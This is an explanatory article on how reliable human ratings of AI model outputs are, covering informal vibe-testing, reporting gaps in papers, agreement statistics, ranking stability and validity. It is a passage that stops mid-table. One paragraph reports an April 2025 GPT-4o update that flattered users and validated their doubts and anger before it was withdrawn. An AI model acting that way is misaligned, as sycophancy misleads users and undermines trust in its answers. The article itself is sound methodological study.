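# How reliable are human ratings of AI model outputs? Informal judgement and controlled elicitation compared

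## What rating a model's output involves

In human evaluation of AI, people judge what a model produces, such as a chatbot's answer, a summary or a translation. Companies and researchers use these judgements to rank models, to back claims about a model's quality or safety, and to check automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) note in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that researchers still treat human judgement as the standard for long, open-ended text, where automated metrics work poorly.

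Procedures for rating a model's output differ a great deal. In the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are right, while another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would miss the deadline. Suppose a second chatbot answers the same question more drily but includes the deadline. People might judge this pair of answers in at least four ways.

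A user trying out models types the same question into two chatbots, knowing which is which, and decides which answer is better. In a published test of this kind, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs Claude with 7 challenging prompts*, the reviewer picked a winner for each prompt and named ChatGPT-5 the overall winner, but called the contest extremely close.

A member of the public might instead compare the two answers on Arena, a voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Arena's *How It Works* explains that a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

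For a research paper, three annotators might each score two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers then average the scores. In professional error marking, trained people mark each error in a text and record its type and severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

The user and the voter may well prefer the friendlier answer without noticing the missing deadline. The annotators may or may not take off a point for it, depending on what they think "helpful" covers. The professionals have to record it if their list of error types includes omissions. Any of these results could be reported as "human evaluation".

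All of these people are raters, meaning people who judge a model's output. An item is one thing to judge, which is a pair of answers for the voter and a single answer for the annotators. Elicitation is how someone obtains the judgement, which covers who gives it, what they judge, the wording they respond to and the conditions they work under. An evaluation claim is the statement about a model that the ratings are meant to support. "People enjoy this chatbot more" and "this chatbot gives citizens complete information" are different claims, and a vote for the friendlier answer is mostly evidence about the first.

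An unvalidated rater is one whose accuracy or consistency on the task nobody has checked. The user and the voter are both unvalidated, and so are the professionals, despite their training, until someone tests them on this task.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating the measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the ratings support how someone interprets them. Tallam points out that ratings can be reliable without being valid, since five reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree with one another and all be wrong.

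### The separate controls

Informal elicitation has no fixed items, tested raters, blinding or planned analysis. Controlled elicitation follows a protocol that specifies some or all of these, and a study can have any one of them without the rest. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) provides a good inventory of these controls. It presents the Human Evaluation Data Sheet, a long form on which researchers record the details of an evaluation, ideally before they run it.

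Someone has to choose which items to rate. Belz and Thomson distinguish between choosing them at random, by hand with a stated criterion, and by hand without one. A person who has already seen the outputs and picks by hand can bias the result, even unintentionally.

Someone also has to choose the raters. The form has questions on whether the raters are experts in the subject, whether the researchers knew them beforehand, and whether any of the researchers were raters. Researchers can also test the raters, for example by slipping in outputs known to be good or bad and checking whether each rater's scores match.

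Instructions define the criterion for raters. Belz and Thomson want researchers to record the exact wording, because two studies can both measure "fluency" but define it differently. The form of the question is a separate choice. Belz and Thomson name ten forms, including scoring an output, choosing the better of two, counting occurrences of a fault and annotating the text.

Blinding means hiding from raters whatever might sway them, most obviously the model's name. The blinding was fairly thorough in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), where three people scored a sample of work that an automated judge had already scored. They did not know which model had helped to produce the work, which experimental condition it came from or what score the automated judge had given it. Hiding the judge's scores also supports another control, independent judgement, in which each rater decides without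 seeing anyone else's verdict. Tallam describes an experiment in which crowd workers who saw an AI's suggested label moved towards it and grew more confident, but did not work any faster.

Showing answers in random or balanced order keeps tiredness and first impressions from affecting one model's ratings more than another's. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant rated 620 answers, given by ten models to the same 62 questions, in about 60 hours of work. A balanced scheme varied the order between participants. Participants also practised on five questions with example answers that covered the whole scale, and model names were hidden during the rating. However, the same participants had earlier put the questions to the ten models themselves, so some may have recognised answers they had collected and known which model gave them.

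The last control is a planned analysis, which means deciding before the ratings arrive how to combine them and which to exclude. The strict form is preregistration, in which researchers file the plan publicly in advance.

On these eight controls the four ways of judging the grant answers typically compare as follows.

| Control | User trying out models | Arena voter | Three annotators in a paper | Professionals marking errors |
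|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Own prompts, often improvised | Own prompt; the site picks the models | Researchers' sample | Organisers' sample |
| Choice and testing of raters | Self-selected, no test | Open to everyone | Students, experts or the authors; few reports of testing | Trained; testing is a separate step |
| Instructions | None | One line: which answer best fits your needs | Written guidelines in about half of papers | Detailed list of error types |
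| Form of the question | Free impression | Choice of the better answer | Score, yes/no or choice | Marked errors |
| Blinding | None | Names hidden until the vote | Varies | Possible, not automatic |
| Random order | None | Fresh draw of models after each vote | Varies | Possible, not automatic |
| Independent judgements | Exposed to reviews and reputation | Separate votes | Usually separate scores | Separate marking, if the protocol requires it |
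| Planned analysis | None | Fixed statistical model | Often a plain average | Fixed weights for errors |

Arena is hard to classify as simply "informal" or "controlled". Only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*, and a fixed statistical model turns the votes into ratings. Its blinding and analysis are therefore stricter than those of many research papers, but it has almost no control over who votes or what they ask. Error marking can be the reverse, with expert raters and detailed instructions but the model's name visible.

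### How users test models informally

The user's way of judging is now called vibe-testing. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers about it and collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and technology news. They recruited the volunteers on social media. Of the volunteers, 47% called themselves AI experts, nearly all the others had a technical background, and 92% used AI tools daily. In this group, 82% had vibe-tested a model.

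Nearly three quarters of them try tasks from their own work, and 65% compare the outputs of different models. Just under half check tone or style, and 45% give deliberately vague instructions to see how the model responds. 51% improvise their prompts, and only 10% keep a consistent set. Only 39% typically run the same prompt again, which I think is the most worrying figure for anyone who wants to compare models this way, because a model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time.

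When judging an answer, 92% of respondents look at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well it fits the way they work. Most (86%) had also used a model that felt clearly better or worse than its scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems. Itzhak and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks miss something, but impressions from a handful of improvised prompts would also differ from benchmark scores by chance. A survey of impressions cannot show which explanation is right.

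Itzhak and colleagues then formalised the practice. They define vibe-testing as adapting both what one asks and how one judges the reply. They listed seven dimensions of the prompt, such as how much it leaves unsaid, and eleven of the judgement, and built a program around them. The program takes a short description of a user and rewrites standard coding problems in that user's voice. Language models then take the same user's point of view to compare two answers.

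For an invented beginner, personalising the prompts raised GPT-5.1's win rate against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B from 3% to 77%. A neutral rewording raised it only to 6%.

The formal version keeps the personal prompts, the personal criteria and the side-by-side reading. It adds a fixed set of problems, judging in both orders and a rule that correct code beats incorrect code before style is considered. It drops stability and safety as criteria, along with any conversation longer than one exchange. It also replaces the human rater with language models, which is the most damaging change. Six graduate students agreed with the automated judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but agreement on the personalised prompts was low, and the team calls that part inconclusive. The reversals come from the personalised prompts, so it is unclear whether real beginners would share the preference.

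Informal judgement can still catch what formal tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the formal evaluations had generally looked good and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some of the expert testers who do the company's "vibe checks" had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though none had explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update anyway and withdrew it within days. These testers were experienced model designers, so the checks were informal in their items and questions, not in who carried them out. This single incident does not show how often such misgivings are false alarms, because OpenAI does not count the launches at which testers had similar misgivings and nothing went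 wrong.

### How controlled published evaluations are

Human evaluation in research papers should be closer to controlled elicitation than to informal judgement. To find out what such papers report, Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 and selected the 1,891 on long-form text generation that used human evaluation. They hand-coded 284 of these, all from 2024 and 2025, for 20 details a reader would need to repeat the study. They excluded translation and code generation.

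Nearly all the papers (98%) name the qualities that raters judged, and 85% give the number of samples. About half include the guidelines for raters, and 46% report how much the raters agreed. Only 22% describe any procedure for ensuring quality, such as training or a pilot study, and 6% mention filtering the data, for example by removing raters who failed an attention check. The typical paper reports 7 of the 20 details, and none reports them all.

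Where papers give the numbers, the median is three annotators and 170 samples. None of the 284 used a power analysis, which researchers use to calculate how many items they need to detect a difference of a given size. Using three annotators seems to be a custom. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined rating-scale experiments in 41 papers from a 2019 conference and found that 57% of the experiments had collected three ratings per item. Three raters may be plenty to detect a large difference on an easy question but far too few to detect a small difference on a hard one, and without a power analysis neither authors nor readers know which is the case.

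Mei and colleagues found that, among papers that give some description of their raters, half used people whom the authors call domain experts, 31% used students and 13% used the paper's own authors. Authors who rate outputs usually know which result would help their paper, so blinding matters most for these raters. Mei and colleagues did not code for blinding or order of presentation, so their figures don't show how papers handled either.

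As far as a reader can tell, much published "human evaluation" is therefore closer to informal judgement than its name suggests. The survey measured only what papers reported. Some researchers surely trained and tested their raters but left this out for lack of space, though an unreported check can't give readers more confidence in a paper's claim. The coders also gave credit for any mention of a detail, however brief, so adequate descriptions must be rarer than the percentages imply. The coders did not always agree with each other. Mei and colleagues put their agreement on yes-or-no questions at 81% in one passage and 73% in another. Errors of that size could move a figure such as 46% by some points, but they could hardly mean that a practice recorded at 6% was in fact common.

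The gaps matter more when the ratings are used to test an automated judge, because errors in the human ratings then carry over into every later use of that judge. At EMNLP, a large conference, the share of papers that had people and language models judge the same qualities was 4% in 2023, 30% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. These figures come from a language model's labels, which matched the hand coders' 76% of the time on this question. Among the hand-coded papers, Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting where human ratings were used to test an automated judge.

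## Reliability: agreement between raters and stability of rankings

To check whether ratings are reliable, a researcher has to decide what to repeat. She could show the same answers to a different rater, or to the same rater two months later. She could recruit a new group of raters and compare their average scores with the first group's, or repeat the study and see whether the models rank in the same order. People use "reliability" for all four, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

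| What the researcher repeats | What this tests | Common measures |
|---|---|---|
| The same items with a different rater | Agreement between raters | Kappa, alpha |
| The same items with the same rater, later | Consistency of one rater | Kappa, or the average gap between two rounds |
| The same items with a new group of raters | Precision of an average | Reliability of the mean score |
| The whole study | Stability of a ranking | Rank correlation, stable ranking probability |

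Authors use the word "stability" differently. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, follow the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff in using it to mean one rater's consistency over time. In research on ranking models, it usually means how consistent the order of the models is.

### Agreement between raters

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same judgement. It is misleading when one judgement is far more common than the other. Suppose two raters check 1,000 chatbot answers for harmful content. Each flags 50 answers (5%), and they give the same judgement on 920 (92%). Two people who each flagged 5% of answers at random would both flag 0.25% of them and both pass 90.25%, so they would agree on 90.5% by chance.

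Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Here it is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. It is low because each rater flagged 50 answers, but only 10 of those were the same. If each rater had flagged half of the answers, the same 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

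Some statisticians see such low values as a defect of kappa. James (2026) describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and changes less when one category dominates. For these 1,000 answers it is 0.91, mostly because both raters passed the same 910 answers. The kappa of 0.16 is more relevant to anyone who needs to know which answers are harmful. Someone who only wants the overall rate of harm might worry less about the low kappa, since both raters put that rate at 5%.

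Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For plain categories, a mismatch counts as 1 and a match as 0, so the example gives 1 − 0.08/0.095, again about 0.16. For scores, the researcher can use the squared distance instead, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

Cohen's kappa applies when two raters sort the same items into categories. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, and Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, as long as every item has the same number of ratings. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with categories or scores, and with missing ratings, which makes it the natural choice when many crowd workers each rate a few items. For two raters who label everything, alpha is roughly equivalent to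 Cohen's kappa, though James calls them equivalent without that qualification. Kappa uses each rater's own rate of flagging items, while alpha pools the two rates, so the results differ when one rater flags much more than the other.

There is no generally accepted rule for how high these numbers should be. Krippendorff advised discarding data below 0.67 and drawing only tentative conclusions from data between 0.67 and 0.8. Another popular scale, by Landis and Koch, labels anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", so a kappa of 0.55 counts as moderate agreement even though Krippendorff's advice would be to discard the data.

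Most published evaluations would fail on Krippendorff's scale. Amidei and colleagues reviewed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 that used people to evaluate computer-generated text, and only 18% reported agreement. Among those that did, Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.53 and alpha 0.62, and even high agreement would not make the ratings valid. Mei and colleagues found that 46% of papers reported agreement in 2024 and 2025, which suggests that reporting has improved, though the two surveys covered different conferences.

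### One rater over time

Two raters may disagree because they hold different but consistent views, or because one of them is close to guessing. Asking each rater to judge some items twice helps tell these cases apart.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged pairs of model responses on a five-point scale. They rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, and the new ratings were all within one point of the originals. Different raters agreed less with each other, with a correlation of 0.69 for the form of the responses and 0.45 for their meaning. The raters seem to have had fairly steady opinions that differed from person to person. However, agreement within one point is a lenient test on a five-point scale, because a rater who wavers between 3 and 4 will always pass it.

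Raters are less consistent when they have to find errors. The experts in *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) marked errors in AI-written descriptions of video clips, and later marked 90 of the descriptions again. For Italian, their agreement with their own earlier marks ranged from a kappa of 0.66 for English-sounding wording down to 0.19 for a missing character name. Some of these categories had fewer than 30 marks, so their figures are rough. In a similar test on translations, described in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), annotators returned to the same documents after two months and marked an overlapping stretch of text as an error in only 30% of cases. Marking errors is partly a search, so a rater can miss an error they marked the first time.

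*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that retesting takes time and money, and that longer sessions may make raters careless, distracted or less strict. If the gap between rounds is short, raters may remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

### When correlation is the better measure

If one rater scores three answers 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, they never agree on a score but rank the answers in the same order. Amidei and colleagues argue that people can hold different and equally valid opinions about qualities such as fluency or usefulness, so raters shouldn't be expected to give identical scores. They think it matters more whether one rater's scores rise and fall with another's, and they recommend reporting a correlation alongside an agreement coefficient.

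Their best example is a set of 5,822 image captions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, too low to be acceptable on Krippendorff's scale, but the rank correlation, measured with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the third systematically scored higher than the second, and the second higher than the first. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in severity, a rater's consistent tendency to score lower than others.

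Krippendorff objects to using correlation as a measure of agreement. Correlation measures how well one rater's scores predict another's through a formula such as Y = a + bX, whereas agreement requires Y = X. The difference matters whenever a claim is about a level, such as the percentage of answers that are acceptable. If a strict rater finds 50% of answers acceptable and a lenient one finds 80%, their underlying scores can correlate perfectly while the published figure depends on who did the rating.

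The gap between 0.52 and 0.98 is also partly due to the difference between the two coefficients. Fleiss' kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as just as large a disagreement as a 1 against a 4. Gamma is the number of item pairs that two raters order the same way minus the number they order in opposite ways, divided by the sum of the two numbers. It ignores all ties, which are common on a four-point scale.

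The earlier example of harmful answers shows how much this can overstate agreement. Pairing each of the 10 answers that both raters flagged with each of the 910 that both passed gives 9,100 pairs that the raters put in the same order. Pairing each of the 40 answers that only the first rater flagged with each of the 40 that only the second flagged gives 1,600 pairs that they put in opposite orders. Gamma is then 7,500/10,700, or 0.70, even though the raters shared only 10 of their 50 flags. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the same data is 0.16, the same as kappa. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other coefficients.

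Correlation between raters is a reasonable guide to reliability when the ratings are used to rank models and every rater has judged every model. If a strict rater judges mostly model A and a lenient one judges mostly model B, the ranking is biased towards model B, even if the two raters' scores would correlate well on shared items.

### What averaging does

Researchers rarely rely on a single rating, and an average can be much more reliable than the ratings that go into it. For scores, one can define reliability as the share of the variance that comes from real differences between items. If a single rating has reliability R, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

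Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.30, real differences make up 0.30 of the variance and error makes up 0.70. Averaging over three raters leaves the real differences unchanged and cuts the error to a third, about 0.23, so reliability is 0.30/0.53, or 0.56. With ten raters, the error falls to 0.07 and reliability rises to 0.30/0.37, or 0.81. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 raters.

*Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) cites a scale on which reliability below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, and 0.75 to 0.90 is good. Using the usual three raters would raise the reliability of these ratings from poor to moderate, and using seven would raise it to 0.75, the threshold for good.

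The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Adding raters does not reduce errors they share, such as a common preference for longer answers.

Averaging over more raters does not make any two of them agree more. *BRIGHTER* (2025), which presents datasets of emotion labels in 28 languages, distinguishes this agreement from the reliability of combined labels, which it measures directly. It splits the ratings at random into two halves, checks how often both halves put an item in the same class, and repeats this 1,000 times. For scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which James notes has separate versions for a single rating and for an average. Readers need to know which version a paper reports, because the same ten raters could have a correlation of 0.30 for a single rating and 0.81 for their average.

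### Stability of a ranking

Averaging over items similarly makes a model's overall score more precise. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect for translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, who marked errors in translated segments, most of them single sentences. The translations came from 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems, counting one human translation in each language as a system. All systems translated the same 181 documents, and three raters judged every output.

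The team compared raters using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For English–Chinese, tau averaged 0.29 on single documents. It rose to 0.85 when the team ranked the systems by each rater's scores over all the documents that two raters shared. Ignoring ties, this means two raters put about 65% of pairs in the same order on single documents and over 92% across all their shared documents. Raters can therefore agree closely on how systems rank overall even when they agree only weakly on how the translations of a single document rank.

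The rise for English–German was smaller, from 0.40 to 0.69, perhaps partly because pairs of raters had fewer shared documents to average over. English–German pairs with any overlap shared between 25 and 52 documents, compared with about 90 for two English–Chinese raters in the same group.

Rankings from two studies can correlate highly even when the studies order some systems differently, because other systems are so far apart that any study will separate them. Riley and colleagues therefore propose a stricter measure, stable ranking probability, which compares studies that use the same method. A comparison passes if the second study gives the same order for every pair of systems that the first found significantly different, whether or not the second study's own differences are significant. Stable ranking probability is the share of comparisons that pass, with each study taking a turn as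 the first.

This measure has a weakness, because a study too small to find any significant difference passes automatically, having no significant result to reverse. This probably does not explain the team's results, since about a dozen other measures they tried led to the same recommendations. A bigger limitation is that they drew hundreds of simulated studies from their own ratings instead of running new ones, so the results describe stability within a pool of six or seven experts per language.

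Their firmest advice is to give one rater all the systems' outputs for the same input. This roughly doubled stability for English–German compared with assigning outputs freely, because a strict rater then lowers every system's score and the differences between systems are preserved. The team also tried an intermediate arrangement, in which each rater received one output from every system but from different documents. This cancels out a rater's general severity but not their reaction to a particular document, and stability usually fell between that of the other two arrangements.

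Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all raters equal workloads, but this produced more stable rankings only for English–German. For English–Chinese, very unequal workloads did better. They attribute the English–Chinese result to the raters, who disagreed a lot on single documents but produced similar overall rankings, so a study in which one rater did most of the work gave much the same ranking whoever that rater was. They expect equal workloads to give more stable rankings once training and clear guidelines have reduced the noise, which is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it.

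The advice on normalisation is weaker still. The recommended version subtracts each rater's average from their scores and divides by the standard deviation, which puts strict and lenient raters on the same scale. It helped most in studies that ignored the other recommendations, and added little to large, well-designed ones. It also removes the original meaning of the scores, so it suits rankings better than claims about how good the translations are.

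Agreement, self-consistency and stability do not always improve together. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators score English–Japanese translations from 0 to 100 while viewing one to four at a time.

| Translations on screen | Average gap between different raters | Average gap between one rater's two scores | Stability of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
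| 1 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Raters were most consistent with themselves when they saw four translations, but agreement between raters and stability were best with three. In a smaller test with four systems, clearer guidelines and a better-labelled scale cut the gap between raters from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Zouhar and colleagues write that stability also rose, but they report 0.964 before the changes and 0.962 after. They measure stability by comparing rankings from random parts of the data with the ranking from all of it. Because each part is included in the full data, the ranking from a new study would probably match less closely. This kind of test also doesn't show whether removing a few well-chosen votes would change the ranking.

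### More items or more raters

Riley and colleagues also looked at how to allocate a fixed number of ratings. Rating every item once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many items twice, so they recommend one rater per item.

Korn and Welty (2026), also at Google, appear to give the opposite advice. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, they write that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Their article summarises work with the Rochester Institute of Technology on data such as toxicity labels.

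Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory, helps to resolve the conflict by splitting the variance of a score into components. The simplest version has two. Item variance is how much a model's quality varies from one item to the next, and residual variance is how much ratings of the same item vary. With N items and K independent ratings of each,

variance of the average = item variance / N + residual variance / (N × K)

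Suppose a researcher can afford 600 ratings and both variances equal 1.

| Split of 600 ratings | Variance of the model's average | Reliability of one item's score |
|---|---|---|
| 600 items, 1 rating each | 0.0033 | 0.50 |
| 200 items, 3 ratings each | 0.0067 | 0.75 |
| 60 items, 10 ratings each | 0.0183 | 0.91 |

Rating 200 items three times gives twice the variance of rating 600 items once. The residual part is the same in every row because the total number of ratings is the same, but the item part grows as the number of items falls. Under this formula, one rating per item is best whether raters or items add more noise, and the relative size of the variances only determines how much worse the alternatives are. Riley and colleagues say instead that the best choice depends on which adds more noise.

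That result holds only if new items take no effort to prepare. If preparing an item takes as much effort as *c* ratings, the best number of ratings per item is √(*c* × residual variance / item variance). With equal variances and items that take as much effort as nine ratings, the best number is three. Items could easily take that much effort if they are long reports or questions that an expert has to write. A researcher with a fixed set of items can only add raters.

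The last column of the table shows the benefit of extra raters. Each item's score becomes more reliable, which matters to anyone who wants to know which answers failed or to test an automated judge one answer at a time.

A single rating per item also cannot show how much raters disagree about each item. Suppose 600 answers are each rated once, and 300 are labelled "harmful". Raters might all agree on which half is harmful, or they might split evenly on every answer, and the data would look the same. Even a researcher who mainly wants a ranking therefore needs several ratings on some of the items to estimate agreement.

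The Google and Rochester work is mostly about spread. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two models, using patterns of human disagreement from five sets of real labels. One model's responses had the same distribution as the human labels, and the other's were slightly distorted. Pandita and colleagues tried between 1 and 500 raters per item to find the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference.

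The best number of raters depended on how they scored the models. When they measured how often a model's majority response matched the human majority, one or two raters per item worked best in four of the five datasets. When they measured how closely the model matched the full range of human responses, the best number ranged from 40 to 240, though the total could still be a modest 250 to 1,000 ratings. When they instead used the width of the confidence interval to choose the number of raters, eight or fewer worked best even for the full range of responses, so "more than ten" is not a general rule even within this paper.

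Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, explain why the value of extra raters depends on the scoring method. If a study only counts which model wins each item, a small change in an item's average rarely changes the winner, so adding raters helps little and adding items helps a lot. If the study measures how far each model is from the human average, any change in that average affects the result, so adding raters does help. With this second measure, they needed at least 25 raters on each of 1,000 items to get a significant result.

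The tasks also differ: in these simulations people supply the labels that a model should reproduce, such as "toxic", while in the translation study they judged the quality of a model's output. There is a strong case for collecting one rating on each of many items to answer the usual question of which model has the better average score. However, a claim about how people disagree about an answer needs many raters per item.

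### Raters who judge many items

The two-part formula treats each rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, a few raters each judge hundreds of items, so each rater's habits affect many ratings. Generalizability theory accounts for this by adding a component for raters.

The earlier example can also be applied to the average difference between two models. If three raters share the 600 items and each judges both models, their severity cancels out, but each may still favour one model slightly more than the others do. If that preference has a variance of 0.01 between raters, averaging over three raters leaves 0.0033. This is as large as the item and residual variances combined, and having the same three people rate more items will not reduce it.

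Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring this in real data in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated studies by drawing items and raters at random from existing datasets, with repeats allowed. In one version, they kept all of each drawn rater's judgements together. In the other, they drew raters separately for each item, so a person's habits no longer carried across items.

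In DICES, one of their datasets, 123 people all rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 5,000 ratings and scoring by majority label, the p-value for the difference between two models was 0.019 when they drew raters afresh and 0.045 when they kept each rater's judgements together. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large if the models were equally good, so drawing raters afresh, the usual shortcut, made the evidence look stronger than it was. In a set of social media comments, where the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch, keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

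The 2026 simulations also cast doubt on some of the earlier advice. For majority labels, *Forest vs Tree* had found that one rater per item was best for DICES and two for D3code, a set of texts that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The simulations put the best numbers at 40 and 100, even when they drew raters afresh for every item. The best number stayed at one only for the social media comments. The variance formula for a plain average does not settle which result is right, because extra raters also make the majority itself more certain. *Forest vs Tree* did not test its recommendations on newly collected ratings, citing the cost. For now, the direction of these results is more trustworthy than any particular number of raters.

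### Repeating whole studies

The most direct test of reliability is to repeat an evaluation with new raters. This is done less often than it should be, partly because papers leave out details a second team would need. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, cite a review of 177 papers with human evaluations in which only about 13% gave enough accessible information to repeat the work confidently. In the ReproHum project, several laboratories repeat one another's evaluations. Their results in 2023 and 2024 often differed from the originals, but the teams also ran into software bugs, departures from the original procedure and different numbers of raters. Because the procedure changed along with the raters, these results do not show how much human judgement alone varies.

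Arvan and Parde's own repeat went better. The original 2021 study compared four systems that rephrase questions. Crowd workers saw one of 200 questions with two rephrasings and chose the one that better kept its meaning. Three people judged each pair. The repeat used the same outputs but recruited workers from Prolific instead of Amazon Mechanical Turk, with different entry requirements and higher pay. Scores run from −100, for a system that loses every comparison, to 100, for one that wins them all.

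| System | Original score | Repeat score |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57.0 |
| SEPARATOR | −6 | 1.4 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −13.4 |
| DiPS | −39 | −45.0 |

The ranking was stable even though raters agreed only moderately. All four systems finished in the same order in the repeat, where Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, too low to be acceptable on Krippendorff's scale.

But most of these systems were far apart, which made the ranking easy to repeat. The gap between SEPARATOR and Latent BoW grew from 6 points in the original to almost 15 in the repeat. The same change in the other direction would have reversed their order. The repeat also used the original questions and outputs, so it tested the effect of new raters but not of new questions.

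## Validity: what the ratings measure

Arvan and Parde's repeat study shows that new raters can reproduce a ranking. But the same thing, such as smoother wording, could have swayed both groups of raters, so the study doesn't show that the winning system best keeps the meaning of a question. This is a problem of validity, which strictly speaking is a property of how the ratings are interpreted, not of the ratings themselves.

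Construct validity concerns whether raters respond to the quality the ratings are meant to measure. If they score chatbot answers for completeness, the scores should fall if the application deadline is removed, but not if only the tone is made colder. Criterion validity concerns whether the scores match something outside the ratings, such as an official's checklist or a program's test results. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) defines ecological validity as how far results generalise to a population or a real-world setting. Raters at a desk might score completeness perfectly, but their scores could still fail to predict how many citizens apply on time if most stop reading before the part that gives the deadline.

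### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement among raters shows that a rating is right only if at least three further assumptions hold: that the raters judged independently, that they responded to the quality in question, and that other competent people would have judged the same way.

Kraus and Kroll illustrate the danger with a study of television violence, which they take from a 1999 paper by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein. By their account, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles focused so much on agreement between coders that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would have accepted that classification, even though the coders agreed on it.

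The UCLA Center for Communication Policy (1997) describes its method differently. It says student monitors logged every violent scene under a deliberately broad definition that included slapstick and sport. Students and staff watched the scenes and discussed their context at weekly meetings, and a programme counted as a problem only after the Center's director ruled on it. Any consistency in the categories would therefore come more from the director's final say than from strict rules.

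At first, the home videos and *Walker* were in the same category, among ten series that raised frequent concerns (Los Angeles Times, *TV Networks' Handling of Violence Praised by Study*, 1995). UCLA criticised the home videos for playing painful falls for laughs and *Walker* for long, graphic fights. An executive at ABC, which broadcast the home videos, objected that most Americans understand a pratfall. In the following year's results, *Walker* still raised frequent concerns, but the home videos raised only occasional ones (Los Angeles Times, 1996).

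Whether the shared category was a mistake depends on what it is taken to measure. It looks like a poor measure of how violent viewers find a show, though one network executive's opinion is weak evidence of what viewers thought. It is easier to defend as a list of shows that might worry parents, since the videos present injuries as funny and without consequences. Under either interpretation, agreement reached in a meeting where the director has the last word adds little support, because the judgements are not independent.

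Detailed rules can also produce agreement while changing what raters measure. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Common Law Annotations* with six pairs of researchers, all co-authors of the paper. Each pair started from the same one-line definitions and wrote its own guidelines for scoring chatbot replies from 1 to 5 on appropriateness, information content and human-likeness. Two pairs scored 50 replies, discussed their disagreements for up to half an hour and rescored the same replies until their kappa averaged 0.7, then repeated the process on new replies. The other four pairs moved to new replies after every discussion, and none reached 0.7.

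The pairs used different rules. For information content, one pair scored how specific a reply was, while another scored its length and factual correctness. For human-likeness, some pairs ignored the preceding conversation and others considered it, so a reply that just copied an earlier line could score high under some guidelines and low under others.

Crowd workers then used the guidelines to score 400 replies. The table shows their average agreement (kappa) with workers who had the same guidelines and with workers who had a different pair's guidelines.

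| Quality | Two pairs that rescored: same guidelines | Different guidelines | Four pairs that did not: same guidelines | Different guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Information content | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
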